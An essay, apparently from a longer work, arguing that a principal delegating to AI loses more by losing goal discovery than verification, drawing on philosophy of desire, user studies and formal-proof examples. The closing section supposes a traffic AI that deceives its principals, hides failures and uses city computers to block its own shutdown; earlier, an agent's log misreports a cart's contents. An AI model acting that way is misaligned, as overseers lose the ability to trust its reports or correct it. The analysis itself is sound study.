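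The council learned from the result that its target was wrong and that it needs a different one for the next round. A Humean would say the council corrected a belief about what the target would bring, while Dewey and Millgram would say it revised an end. On both accounts, the auditor who checked the 30-minute figure would have missed the problem, so goal discovery doesn't depend on settling the dispute. Hume's view does rule out a principal who knows all the relevant facts and still wants the wrong thing. But results would be of little help to that principal, who would have foreseen the whole outcome.

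The two views do differ about whether anything could replace living with a result. In Hume's example, someone else can correct his mistake about the fruit without his having to taste it. If the council had a false belief about tiredness, a consultant with good data on late buses could have corrected it before anyone changed a traffic signal. If Michelle's enthusiasm was itself the observation, a well-written report on the pleasures of tree care would have been a weaker substitute. Millgram doesn't dismiss such reports, though, and he gives a chapter of his book to what people learn about ends from the testimony of others.

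### Getting what one asked for and being satisfied

If people can be wrong about what they want, one possible view is that they really want whatever would leave them content. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a similar theory of desire in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He describes a "behaviour-cycle", a series of actions that continues, unless interrupted, until a more or less definite state of affairs comes about. Discomfort starts the cycle, and its purpose is the state of affairs that brings rest. A hungry animal is restless until it finds food, so on this theory it desires food.

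On this theory, desire is, in Russell's words, "a push, not a pull". People also have beliefs about what will bring them rest, but Russell points out that these can be mistaken. Only experience can show what will calm a person. The council's 30-minute target would then be a guess about what will end its discomfort over the complaints, and the council could find out what it had wanted by trying things until it felt better.

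Russell's former student Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and somebody punched him in the stomach, so that he lost his appetite, then by this theory the punch was what he had wanted all along. Griffin's *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* points out that Russell had earlier used essentially the same argument against William James's theory of knowledge, and finds no good explanation of why he thought his own theory was exempt.

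A council that set out to improve traffic could stop the letters of complaint by closing its complaints office. The councillors would relax, but hardly anyone would say that they had wanted a closed office all along.

Wittgenstein thought that a wish specifies its own object, much as a thought specifies what would make it true. Someone who wishes for an apple may be content after eating a pear, but the wish was still for an apple. In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020), Baumann calls a desire fulfilled when the person gets what the desire was for, and satisfied when the restlessness ends. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats one and is still hungry, her desire is fulfilled but not satisfied. If she eats a cheese sandwich instead and feels much better, her desire is satisfied but not fulfilled.

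Similarly, the 29-minute average fulfilled the council's wish without satisfying anyone who had to live with the lorries. Verification checks only whether the wish was fulfilled. If people are unhappy afterwards, the council has a reason to question the goal. Their contentment wouldn't prove the goal right, though, because the council would also need to know why they were content.

Baumann thinks Wittgenstein's reply doesn't fully refute Russell. He argues that rational knowledge of one's own desires connects their fulfilment with satisfaction. It would be odd to say that a councillor knows what she wants if she is disappointed every time she gets it.

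### Discovery or only change

If each round of goal refinement only replaced one preference with another, the council would lose little when the letters stopped arriving, because it would just keep the preference it had.

Some revisions settle a question nobody had answered before. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish uncertainty about a standard, which more learning can reduce, from indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists. Suppose the council has to decide how many minutes of commuters' time are worth a night's sleep on a side street. The council can find out what residents think if they already have a settled view, but if nobody has ever had to compare the two, there may be no answer until people argue it through and decide. The council would still want to see results before deciding, to know how much sleep and how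 many minutes were at stake.

Where there is something to discover, three tests might separate a discovery from a mere change of view: whether the earlier self would accept the reason for the new view, whether the new view survives more information, and whether the party whose work is being judged caused it. The second test is close to Dewey's account of the good as what people desire and approve of on calm, informed reflection, though he thought that such reflection never reaches a final end.

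Changing the goal from short journeys to predictable ones does well on all of them. The original councillors would have understood the reason for the change if someone had told them that people left home half an hour early to be safe. More records of late buses would strengthen the case for it, and the AI did nothing to make anyone prefer punctual buses. Three other kinds of revision cause more trouble.

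In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable. The book is about adaptive preferences, which are preferences that people adjust to what they can get. Suppose that a year after the bus stops closed, a survey finds that most of the former passengers no longer care to go into town. The council might conclude that the stops had never mattered.

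The passengers' earlier selves would not have accepted the reason for their indifference, because being unable to get to a town doesn't show that it isn't worth visiting. The council could also reopen a stop and see whether people lose their indifference and start using it again. But a woman who has spent ten years arranging her life around staying at home may not take the bus even if it stops outside her door. Her view stays the same despite the new information, yet it still looks like sour grapes. Asking what caused her view helps here, because the AI closed the stop and so helped produce the contentment that now makes its plan look good.

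Some adjustments to circumstances differ from the fox's. Fourati and colleagues draw on the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people often settle for a good enough result, and that they revise what counts as good enough as they learn what is attainable. A council that accepts 34 minutes after learning that 30 would mean losing its bus stops is being sensible. Unlike the fox, who has to deny that the grapes would taste good, the council can still say that 30 minutes would be better if it didn't have to give anything up.

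Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck made the difference. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same decision as worse when they hear that it ended badly, even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. Suppose the council retimes the signals near the hospital, knowing this has a 1-in-50 chance of delaying an ambulance in the first month. An ambulance gets stuck, and the horrified councillors abandon the target.

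The councillors' earlier selves could reply that they had considered this risk and thought it worth taking. Figures from many other cities that took the same risk without trouble might also weaken the new view. Asking who caused the change doesn't help when the cause was chance. Still, the councillors may have learned from bad luck that the odds were worse than they had believed, or that they had taken an ambulance delay too lightly when it was only a number in a report. This last lesson is hard to tell from outcome bias, since the same shock could produce either. A single result is therefore weak evidence about a goal, and good luck can also make a bad goal look right.

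In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known examples are having a child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. A person who has never been a vampire can't work out what it would be like for her. Every vampire she asks may recommend it, but becoming vampires has changed what they care about.

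The earlier self is a poor judge here, because she may not be able to grasp the reason that would later convince her. Fourati and colleagues describe a mild version. An AI correctly predicts that the user who asked for a modern coffee shop will come to prefer the neighbourhood café, so it shows her the café at once. She may turn it down because she hasn't yet made the comparisons that would have changed her mind. She could still discover something by making them.

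More information may not settle the matter either. However much they learn, a mother can still think her life is better with children, and her childless friend can still think her own is better without them. Two people can start with much the same goals, have different experiences and end up with different goals that they are equally sure of.

A good teacher changes people's views too, so asking who caused a change is not enough. Fourati and colleagues reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that undermines a person's ability to notice it, examine it, argue with it or redirect it. Millgram's argument about the young men with attaché cases suggests a way to apply that distinction to AI systems that shift their users' preferences. The principal can learn what produced the new view and see whether they still hold it. The fox would have trouble calling the grapes sour if he admitted that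 he said so because he couldn't reach them. A user who learns that a supplier added a very expensive option only to make the middle one look reasonable may go back to the cheap one.

A mother can know that having a child made her value being a parent, without valuing it any less. That is a good reason to respect her new goal, but it doesn't show that her old one was wrong. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to find out who they would become. An individual can answer that for herself, but a council considering permanently closing its city centre to cars would be answering for everyone who lives there, including those who would rather not find out.

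## Evidence that people learn what they want by seeing results

Michelle with her office plants and Dewey's man who needs a suit are philosophers' examples, and philosophers can choose examples that fit their arguments. To find out whether people commonly learn what they want by seeing results, researchers can watch them work. Most of the evidence comes from software, because people can try one version of a program before asking for the next.

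### Specifying and prototyping

*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) reports an experiment in which seven teams of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent ten weeks in 1982 building the same product, a program that estimates the cost of software projects. Four teams had to write down what the program should do and then how they would design it. The other three wrote neither document but had to show a prototype, a rough working version, about halfway through. According to Kwan and Berry's survey of such studies, *Specify First or Build First?*, the course leaders commented on both the documents and the prototypes, so every team got criticism along the way, but only the three prototyping teams got it on a working program.

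The researchers tried the finished programs and scored them from 0 to 10 on four qualities. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the average scores.

| | Three prototyping teams | Four specifying teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
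| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |

The prototyping teams made programs that were easier to use and learn, with about 45% less work. At least two-thirds of the code was for the user interface, and people mostly find out that a menu is confusing by trying to use it. The specifying teams did better on features and crash protection, which are easier to list in advance.

Kwan and Berry also write that when someone proposed a new feature, a specifying team would cheerfully call it "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would agree to add it if there was time. Adding to a goal on paper takes almost no work. The prototyping teams had a better idea of how much work each feature would take, which is part of knowing whether a goal is worth having.

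However, members of the prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the others, which could explain some of the hours saved. With only seven teams, one very good programmer could also shift an average. And the students presumably had no use for a cost estimator, so they couldn't discover that they had wanted something else. The result is what one would expect if people learn from early versions, but the experiment measured products and hours and didn't measure whether what anyone wanted had changed.

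In 1990, two more teams built the same program at Aalborg University in Denmark, using both specifications and prototypes. Their average scores on the four qualities ranged from 6.00 to 7.84, while the specifying teams had scored only 3.25 for ease of use. But the new teams had better tools and fewer other courses, and they worked 743 hours per team, so Mathiassen and colleagues caution against comparing the raw scores.

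People can also improve a goal without seeing any results. Kwan and Berry describe a project to build a national control system for power plants, whose start was delayed twice by a lack of money. The analysts used the delays to revise their requirements. While writing the second version, they realised that a project based on the first would have been hopeless. In the third, they dropped the plan to build the system from scratch in favour of software that power plants elsewhere already used. Some of what looks like learning from results may therefore come from spending longer on the question.

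### Criteria drift

A company that uses a language model to write thousands of product descriptions can't read them all, so it may have a second model grade them, but somebody still has to decide what counts as good. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool to help with this and watched nine people who had built products with language models use it for up to 40 minutes each. The participants worked with 100 tweets and a model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known names from each. Their task was to mark outputs good or bad and come up with criteria that a program could apply to the rest.

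The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they needed to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People added criteria when they saw a type of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns. Five of the nine participants added criteria, and the same five reinterpreted them.

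Another participant noticed that some outputs copied a hashtag such as #Nike, while others listed plain "Nike", and wasn't sure whether a ban on hashtags should cover both. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two others gave opposite answers to the same question. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. An automatic grader built from those grades would have applied a standard that the participant no longer held.

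Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep coming. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep raising new questions. The 40-minute sessions were too short to test this. The participants also presumably had no use for names from strangers' tweets, so they had little basis for judging whether a revised criterion was better. A marketing manager who wanted to know which companies people were complaining about could have said whether "most" was good enough. The study is good evidence that people's standards change as they grade, but weaker evidence that the changes bring those standards closer to what people have reason to want.

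*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in tasks with more at stake. Twelve people with experience of AI graders each refined a model's scores for one of four kinds of material, including patient records, student essays and job applications. They discovered their criteria gradually as they read, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of taking in so many records. Someone who has read only five job applications, for example, doesn't yet know how applicants differ. If so, participants were learning facts about the records, which is consistent with Hume's view. Three of the researchers, including Shankar, had also worked on the 2024 study, so this is not independent confirmation.

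### Goals that moved during the task

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave twelve employees of a large technology firm tasks closer to everyday life. The participants used a web-browsing AI agent to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Each participant also gave it a task of their own.

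Seven of the twelve changed what they were asking for after seeing all or part of a result. Five added things, such as dishes they noticed on the menu. Three wanted a different format, and one asked for a table comparing several vendors after problems with the restaurant's site. Some made more than one kind of change. The aquarium question had no single answer because ticket prices varied by day. The three people who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as the average price or the weekend price, and could hardly have chosen one before they knew that prices varied.

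People also had trouble verifying the results. Ten of the twelve aquarium answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order and believed the agent's log, which listed all three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. This person had changed the goal and also failed to notice that the agent hadn't delivered on it.

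Most of these changes were minor. Someone who sees fries on a menu and orders them has learned that fries are available, but choosing the pizza wasn't a mistake. None of the reported changes involved deciding that a task wasn't worth doing, and participants had little reason to decide that, since the researchers had set three of the four tasks.

People who choose their own projects also change their plans as they go. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied programming by conversation, in which a person tells an AI what to build and leaves most of the code to it. They analysed five videos, totalling about eight and a half hours, of people thinking aloud as they worked on four projects. In every video, the person's ideas grew beyond the original plan. One man found while testing a chat program that it needed a stop button. Another, building a tool for job applications, removed a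 box the AI had added to show a completion rate and noticed the login button was missing. Unlike the tweet graders, these programmers had real plans for what they were making, but they had also chosen to work in front of an audience. They mostly discovered missing parts and kept the projects they had started with.

### Knowable and discoverable requirements

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a clearer case of a goal that was wrong. Weber had an AI assistant build a system for grading university exams, without writing any of the code herself. On the third day, it finished a report to show to students at meetings about their grades. The report matched its specification, which called for a checkbox for each grading criterion, and passed its tests. Only when Weber used the report did it become clear that students at the meetings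 needed feedback they could read. Two revisions, each taking minutes, replaced the checkboxes with written explanations.

In most software projects, a mistake like this could come from a customer and a programmer misunderstanding each other. Weber was the developer, the grading expert and the intended user, so she didn't have to explain her needs to a colleague. But the misunderstanding may not have been entirely hers, because the assistant drafted the specifications for her approval.

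Weber and colleagues draw on this and similar experiences to distinguish knowable from discoverable requirements. People can settle knowable requirements in advance and write tests for them. In the grading system, these included the data-protection rules, how the system stored data and the main steps of grading. Discoverable requirements, such as what makes a report useful in a meeting, become clear only when someone uses a running version. Most requirements fall between the two. The data-protection rules were fixed, for instance, but Weber still had to discover what the related screens should look like.

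Weber and colleagues recommend specifying what can be known in advance and building a version to find out the rest. They argue that AI has made this approach more attractive, because working out an unspoken requirement beforehand can now take longer than building something and reacting to it.

This is one developer's account of her own project, and the missed need is its only clear example of a wrong goal. Several of the other problems in it were failures to deliver. Four features passed every test and then broke in real use, and edits to one exam appeared in another after several hundred tests had passed. Weber also found these faults by using the system. She often checked in a single look whether it worked and whether it was what she wanted, as the baker could with her market survey.

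### Do people just fit their criteria to what they see?

When people look at results, they may only be adjusting their standards to fit what they see, rather than discovering what they want. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* and compare it to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

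The study included five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had received nutrition advice or tutoring. Each participant wrote criteria for AI answers to three requests, such as whether a breakfast cereal would suit a particular person. They spent about ten minutes on each request before seeing any answers, then about fifteen more reading three answers and revising their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

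Many of the later criteria described things the answers already did. After seeing an answer that opened by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should give their verdict right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The later figures count only new or revised criteria, so the drop doesn't mean that the dietitians gave up on follow-up questions, but their attention had clearly moved to what the answers contained.

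The two tweet graders who relaxed "all" to "most" may have been doing something similar, since they changed the standard to suit outputs that didn't meet it. Sarkar and Drosos also found that an AI's early choices can steer a project, which they call "context momentum". In a video outside their main sample, a man building an exchange-rate app wanted figures for a range of dates but didn't say so. The AI built a version that let him pick only one date, and he accepted it. When he later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the app, the AI again wrote code that fetched only one date. His aim hadn't changed, but accepting the first version had made it harder to reach. Sarkar and Drosos think early choices can also shape aims. The maker of an animated diagram decided to add the animation only after seeing what the AI had built so far, and a different first version might have led to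 a different idea.

Overfitting doesn't explain everything that Szymanski and colleagues saw. The dietitians and teachers also wrote criteria about what was wrong or missing, which they couldn't have copied from the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The language models' new criteria mostly described what the answers contained, and hardly ever what they lacked. For one request, a language model added a criterion that answers should explain the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly foods raise blood sugar. A dietitian given the same material wrote that answers shouldn't use the term at all, judging them by a standard she already had.

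Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs. That would protect the criteria from overfitting but also prevent the kind of discovery Weber made on her third day. They suggest that experts review the outputs afterwards if there is money for it.

### An experiment that could separate the two

The existing studies can't show how much of the change is discovery, partly because everyone in a study usually saw the same outputs. The dietitians all read the same three answers to each request, so if they changed in the same direction, they may have all found something true about nutrition advice or all been influenced by the same text.

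A better experiment would recruit maths teachers who plan to use an AI tutor in their own classes. Each would write criteria for a good answer before seeing any, then researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. One group would read answers that open with the solution and use bullet points. Another would read answers with the same content, but written in plain paragraphs that end with the solution. The third would instead spend the same time reconsidering their criteria, as the power-plant analysts did, so that the researchers could subtract the effect of extra thought.

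If people fit their criteria to what they see, the first group will start asking for bullet points and the second won't. That difference alone wouldn't prove overfitting, because bullet points might really help, and the second group would have had no chance to find out. So the two groups would next read each other's answers. If the teachers had made a discovery, it should survive the new information, as the previous section suggested, and the two groups' criteria should move closer together. If they had overfitted, each teacher's criteria would tend to match whatever that teacher had read last. If the groups stayed apart, each content with its own standard, that would suggest the teachers had formed a preference where they had none before.

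The last step would use answers that no teacher had seen. The researchers would select some by each teacher's original criteria and some by the revised ones, and use both sets in class for a month without telling the teacher which was which. They would then compare what the pupils had learned from each set and which answers the teacher wanted to keep. If the revised criteria did no better than the originals, the teacher had probably learned little from the first batch except what was in it. Machine-learning researchers check for overfitting the same way, by testing a model on data left out of its training. Szymanski and colleagues note that they didn't test whether any of their participants' criteria led to more reliable scores.

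### From small tasks to policies

In most of these studies, people worked on small tasks for a few hours at most. They usually saw the result on a screen within minutes and could ask for another if they didn't like it. A city council may wait years for its results, which mostly affect other people, and it can't undo the sleep residents lost to lorry noise.

The nearest thing to larger-scale evidence is a study by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, which Kwan and Berry summarise. It covered 29 products from 17 internet software companies in the 1990s. A panel of 14 industry observers tended to give higher ratings to products whose companies had got market feedback early in development. However, the companies reported their timetables from memory, and well-run companies may both seek feedback early and make better products for other reasons.

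Evidence for thinking ahead also comes from very large projects, which can't be thrown away and redone in minutes as Weber's report could. Kwan and Berry reproduce figures for 25 NASA projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope. When planners spent about 4% of the development cost on studying the problem first, the cost overrun could reach 165%, and when they spent 23%, it could be as low as 20%. Kwan and Berry suggest that longer study may have led to more realistic budgets, fewer expensive mistakes or both. The figures show how costly it is to begin before thinking a project through, but not whether the projects had the right goals.

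Any conclusion about policies is therefore an inference from these small tasks. A policy has many more effects than a pizza order, so arguably more about it is unknowable in advance and there is more to learn from the results. But those results are harder to interpret. If complaints about traffic fall after the council changes its target, the reason could be the new target, a mild winter or a rise in the price of petrol. The tweet graders could compare 100 outputs within an hour, and their standards may still have drifted towards the outputs they happened to see. The council sees one result at a time, from one city, so it has even less evidence for judging whether it has learned something about its aims or is only reacting to an unusual year.

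## The argument that losing goal discovery is the worse loss

One city's results are weak evidence, but the council may have no better way to find out that its target was misconceived. The claim that a principal who works by goal refinement is worse off losing goal discovery than losing verification rests on four premises.

1. Verification takes the goal as given, so no number of passed checks reveals a bad goal.
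2. A principal can hand a stated criterion to tests, proofs, auditors or other AIs, but judging the goal takes standards that nobody has written down.
3. A principal who loses verification is left with a doubt they know about, while one who loses goal discovery sees what looks like success.
4. Each round of refinement builds on the last, so an error that nobody notices carries forward.

If all four are true, a council that lost verification would notice and could find someone else to do the checking. A council that lost goal discovery would get no warning from its checks, couldn't hire a replacement, and would keep setting new targets based on the old mistake.

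### Passed checks and bad goals

Mathematical proof is a good way to test whether passed checks miss bad goals only because most checks are sloppy. A proof covers every input a program could receive, while ordinary tests try only some.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a programmer who wants to sort a list. Her specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores the list and returns an empty one meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A computer could prove the program correct, and she would still have lost her data. Their test cases include 182 in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, where the specification doesn't match the written requirement. All 182 pass the checker, but the people who built the cases made sure they would. The result therefore shows that specifications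 can be wrong even when every proof passes, but not how often this happens.

The reason is visible in what a proof of this kind establishes, which *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) sets out. To verify a program P is to prove, for all starting states s and final states t, that

if φ(s) holds and P turns s into t, then ψ(s, t) holds.

Here φ describes the inputs the program has to handle and ψ describes an acceptable result. Somebody has to choose both before the proof can start. The formula doesn't include the reason anyone wanted the list sorted, so an AI agent that writes its own specification could choose a φ that admits only one-item lists, and the proof would still succeed.

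The programmer knew all along that she wanted her data back, so her mistake was in the wording. Suppose she corrects it and gets her customers sorted by surname, but when she sets out to deliver leaflets, she realises she needed the customers sorted by street. The code matches the specification, and the specification matches what she asked for. There is no higher description to check her request against. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that code can be tested against specifications, "but who tests the specifications?" He answers that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

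A passed check can still make people suspicious. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements, many of them unsolved problems, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. AI systems regularly try to prove or disprove them. When people inspect the successes, they mostly find that someone had mistranslated the problem into Lean. A mathematician who sees a famous problem solved in an afternoon has reason to wonder whether the Lean statement matches the original problem, and the council might likewise wonder about a 29-minute average that arrived overnight. But this suspicion comes from what people already know about the problem. The checker accepts any valid proof, even if the statement is wrong, so the project has people inspect every result on an open conjecture.

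### Handing over a written criterion

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says he doesn't understand the proof yet, but the computer is much pickier than he is.

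Mathematicians could hand this job to a machine because they had long agreed on what counted as success. Software engineers are starting to do the same. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected this, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and an AI can try again. He also expected writing the right specification to become the hard part.

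An experiment at Anthropic comes close to measuring how much a written criterion helps. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. In some trials they also stated the rule, and in others the model had to infer it from the code.

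| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The model found nearly all the bugs when it had the rule, but missed about half or more when it didn't. However, newer models are better at inferring the rules. Using code review alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement could be memory, since the later models had evidently seen many of the older bugs in training. But of the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found none, one and five respectively.

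So AI can apply some standards that nobody has written down. The rules in this experiment were implicit in the code, and a good programmer could have worked them out. The traffic software contains no clues about how much residents mind lorries, and some residents had never thought about it until the lorries came.

Writing a criterion down is also harder than applying one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked language models to judge whether individual programs were correct, which they did fairly well. They then asked the same models to write tests that would separate correct programs from incorrect ones. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, because the models invented requirements. Most of these were smaller models answering in one go, and the models did far better when the task came with a compact rule they could restate, which few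 human aims have. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a simple model of human effort to argue that even if a computer could check every result perfectly and without human effort, a person would still have to specify what they want, and that this work grows with how much of the task is new.

A council can therefore hand over much of its checking once it has a criterion. It can also get help judging the goal, but that help is least reliable on points nobody has considered.

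### Known doubt and apparent success

If the council finds out that it can't trust its sensors, it knows exactly what is in doubt and can send someone out with a stopwatch to check.

If the residents' letters stop arriving instead, the councillors see a target met and no complaints, just as they would if the plan had worked very well. Even if someone points out that the letters have stopped, the councillors would still need to find out whether something is wrong that they haven't thought of, and they can't do that with a stopwatch.

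Chen and colleagues found a version of this difficulty when they planted errors in answer keys and had language models look for them. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as they noticed missing ones. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page but has to think of a missing one. In a set of 43,227 scored items from a system in commercial use, omissions outnumbered other errors in the answer keys by about ten to one.

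People miss omissions too. Lahiri describes a specification, written by the AI model GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated test later showed that an empty list would satisfy it, as with the sorting program. A reader of the council's target is in the same position as those experts, because a shorter commute is a reasonable goal and the problem is what the target leaves out.

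The contrast is less sharp than the premise suggests, though. Lost verification can also look like success, if the AI reports 29 minutes and the council doesn't know the figure is false. Residents can often correct the error because they know how long they spend in traffic. If journeys still take 40 minutes, their letters will expose the false report. The sensors can't reveal a bad target in the same way.

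### Errors that carry forward

Refinement worked as intended on one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that a website had stated the problem vaguely. A contributor named Barreto obtained an AI proof of one version, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant that version. Members of the site's forum then worked out the intended version. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, whether its argument could be upgraded to cover it, and the model solved that version too.

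The earlier proof was valid, so if nobody had asked which question mattered, it could have been recorded as the solution, and other mathematicians might have built on it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns of the same risk in AI's work on Erdős's problems in general, since proving a weakened statement doesn't settle the conjecture people care about.

A mistake can become more expensive for the council to reverse with each round, and by the fifth, reopening the closed stops would cost far more than after the first. Having reached 30 minutes without hearing a complaint, the council asks for 27. It buys buses suited to long gaps between stops and sells the old shelters. Its planners become skilled at saving minutes, and the ones who used to visit neighbourhoods retire.

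Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when developers train it with a flawed criterion. Training with answer keys written by a language model lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on a task with exact answers and by 18.5 points on a task about synonyms, although the dictionary used to score the synonym task was missing some synonyms. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts something similar for whole economies. In its model, companies deploy AI agents that meet measurable targets but depart from what people intended, and a hidden debt builds up. This prediction is theoretical, as are the theorems about how far an incomplete goal can lead an AI astray.

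Not every inherited error grows. *Formal Conjectures* includes a frozen set of 100 statements so developers can compare AI systems over time. An audit found at least 14 that didn't match the intended mathematics. The project never corrects a frozen version, so each new score inherits the errors. But seven of the 14 are valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four can't be proved, and only three make the task easier, so the scores are hardly affected.

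False reports also affect later rounds. If the true average is still 40 and the council believes it is 29, it will set every later target from the wrong baseline. Building on earlier rounds makes both false reports and wrong goals more harmful, so which loss is worse depends on which kind of error stays hidden longer.

### An illustration with invented probabilities

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows what each kind of evidence can reveal about a goal. Suppose the goal is wrong with probability 0.2, the AI independently fails to deliver with probability 0.2, and either failure makes the result bad. Out of 100 councils in this position, we would expect the following.

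| | Sound goal | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| **AI delivered** | 64 (good result) | 16 (bad result) |
| **AI failed to deliver** | 16 (bad result) | 4 (bad result) |

A council that learns only that the AI delivered is one of the 80 in the top row. Of those, 16 have the wrong goal, so the chance of a wrong goal is still 0.2, the same as before the check. Learning only that the AI failed doesn't change that chance either, since 4 of the 20 councils in the bottom row have the wrong goal.

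A council that learns only that the result is bad is one of 36, and 20 of those have the wrong goal:

P(wrong goal | bad result) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.36 ≈ 0.56.

If the council learns both that the result is bad and that the AI delivered, it must be one of the 16 at the top right, and the probability rises to 1.

By symmetry, the chance that the AI failed also rises from 0.2 to 0.56 after a bad result. The letters are therefore evidence about both the goal and the AI's work, while the sensors are evidence only about the work.

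Two of the assumptions favour the argument. If ambitious goals are both harder to achieve and more often misconceived, a failure to deliver would be some evidence against the goal. The calculation also assumes that the council recognises every bad result, but it might miss a slow harm like the corner shop losing its customers.

### Blaming the goal without verification

The same figures support a serious objection. After a bad result, the probability that the goal was wrong is 0.56, which is too low to count as discovering that it was. A council that changed its goal after every bad result would discard a sound one in 16 of 36 cases. To do better, it needs to know whether the AI delivered. On this view, goal discovery depends on verification but not the other way round, so losing verification must be the greater loss because some goal discovery is lost with it.

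Part of the reply is that the council can try again. Suppose it keeps the same goal for n rounds and each attempt at delivery fails independently with probability 0.2. After n bad results in a row,

P(wrong goal) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ).

That gives 0.56 after one bad result, 0.86 after two and 0.97 after three. A council with perfect sensors and no letters could confirm delivery a hundred times, and the figure would still be 0.2.

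Residents also describe in their letters what is wrong. A resident who complains about lorries at three in the morning isn't complaining that the average commute missed its target. The council can see from the plan that the AI sent the lorries down her street, and conclude that the target allowed it, without knowing whether the average is 29 or 33.

The reply fails if the AI keeps making the same mistake. An AI that mistimes the same signals in every round will keep producing bad results even if the goal is sound, and the council's estimate will stay at 0.56 however long it waits. The reply is also weak when the AI is unreliable. If delivery fails 80% of the time, a single bad result raises the chance of a wrong goal only from 0.2 to 0.24, because the AI would probably have failed even with a sound goal. If delivery fails 2% of the time, the same result raises it to 0.93. A principal can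 most easily do without verification when the AI rarely fails, but may have trouble knowing how often it fails without verification.

### An AI that secretly fails to deliver

The calculation treats a failed delivery as an accident. An AI that deceives its principal can choose when to fail and can hide it, and the harm can be worse than a slow commute. Suppose the traffic AI cuts the average to 29 minutes but also uses its access to the city's computers to make sure nobody can shut it down. The residents are happy, so they send no letters. By the time anyone notices, the council may no longer be able to revise anything. A misconceived traffic target makes people lose sleep, but there is no obvious upper limit on the harm from an AI that works against the people who rely on it.

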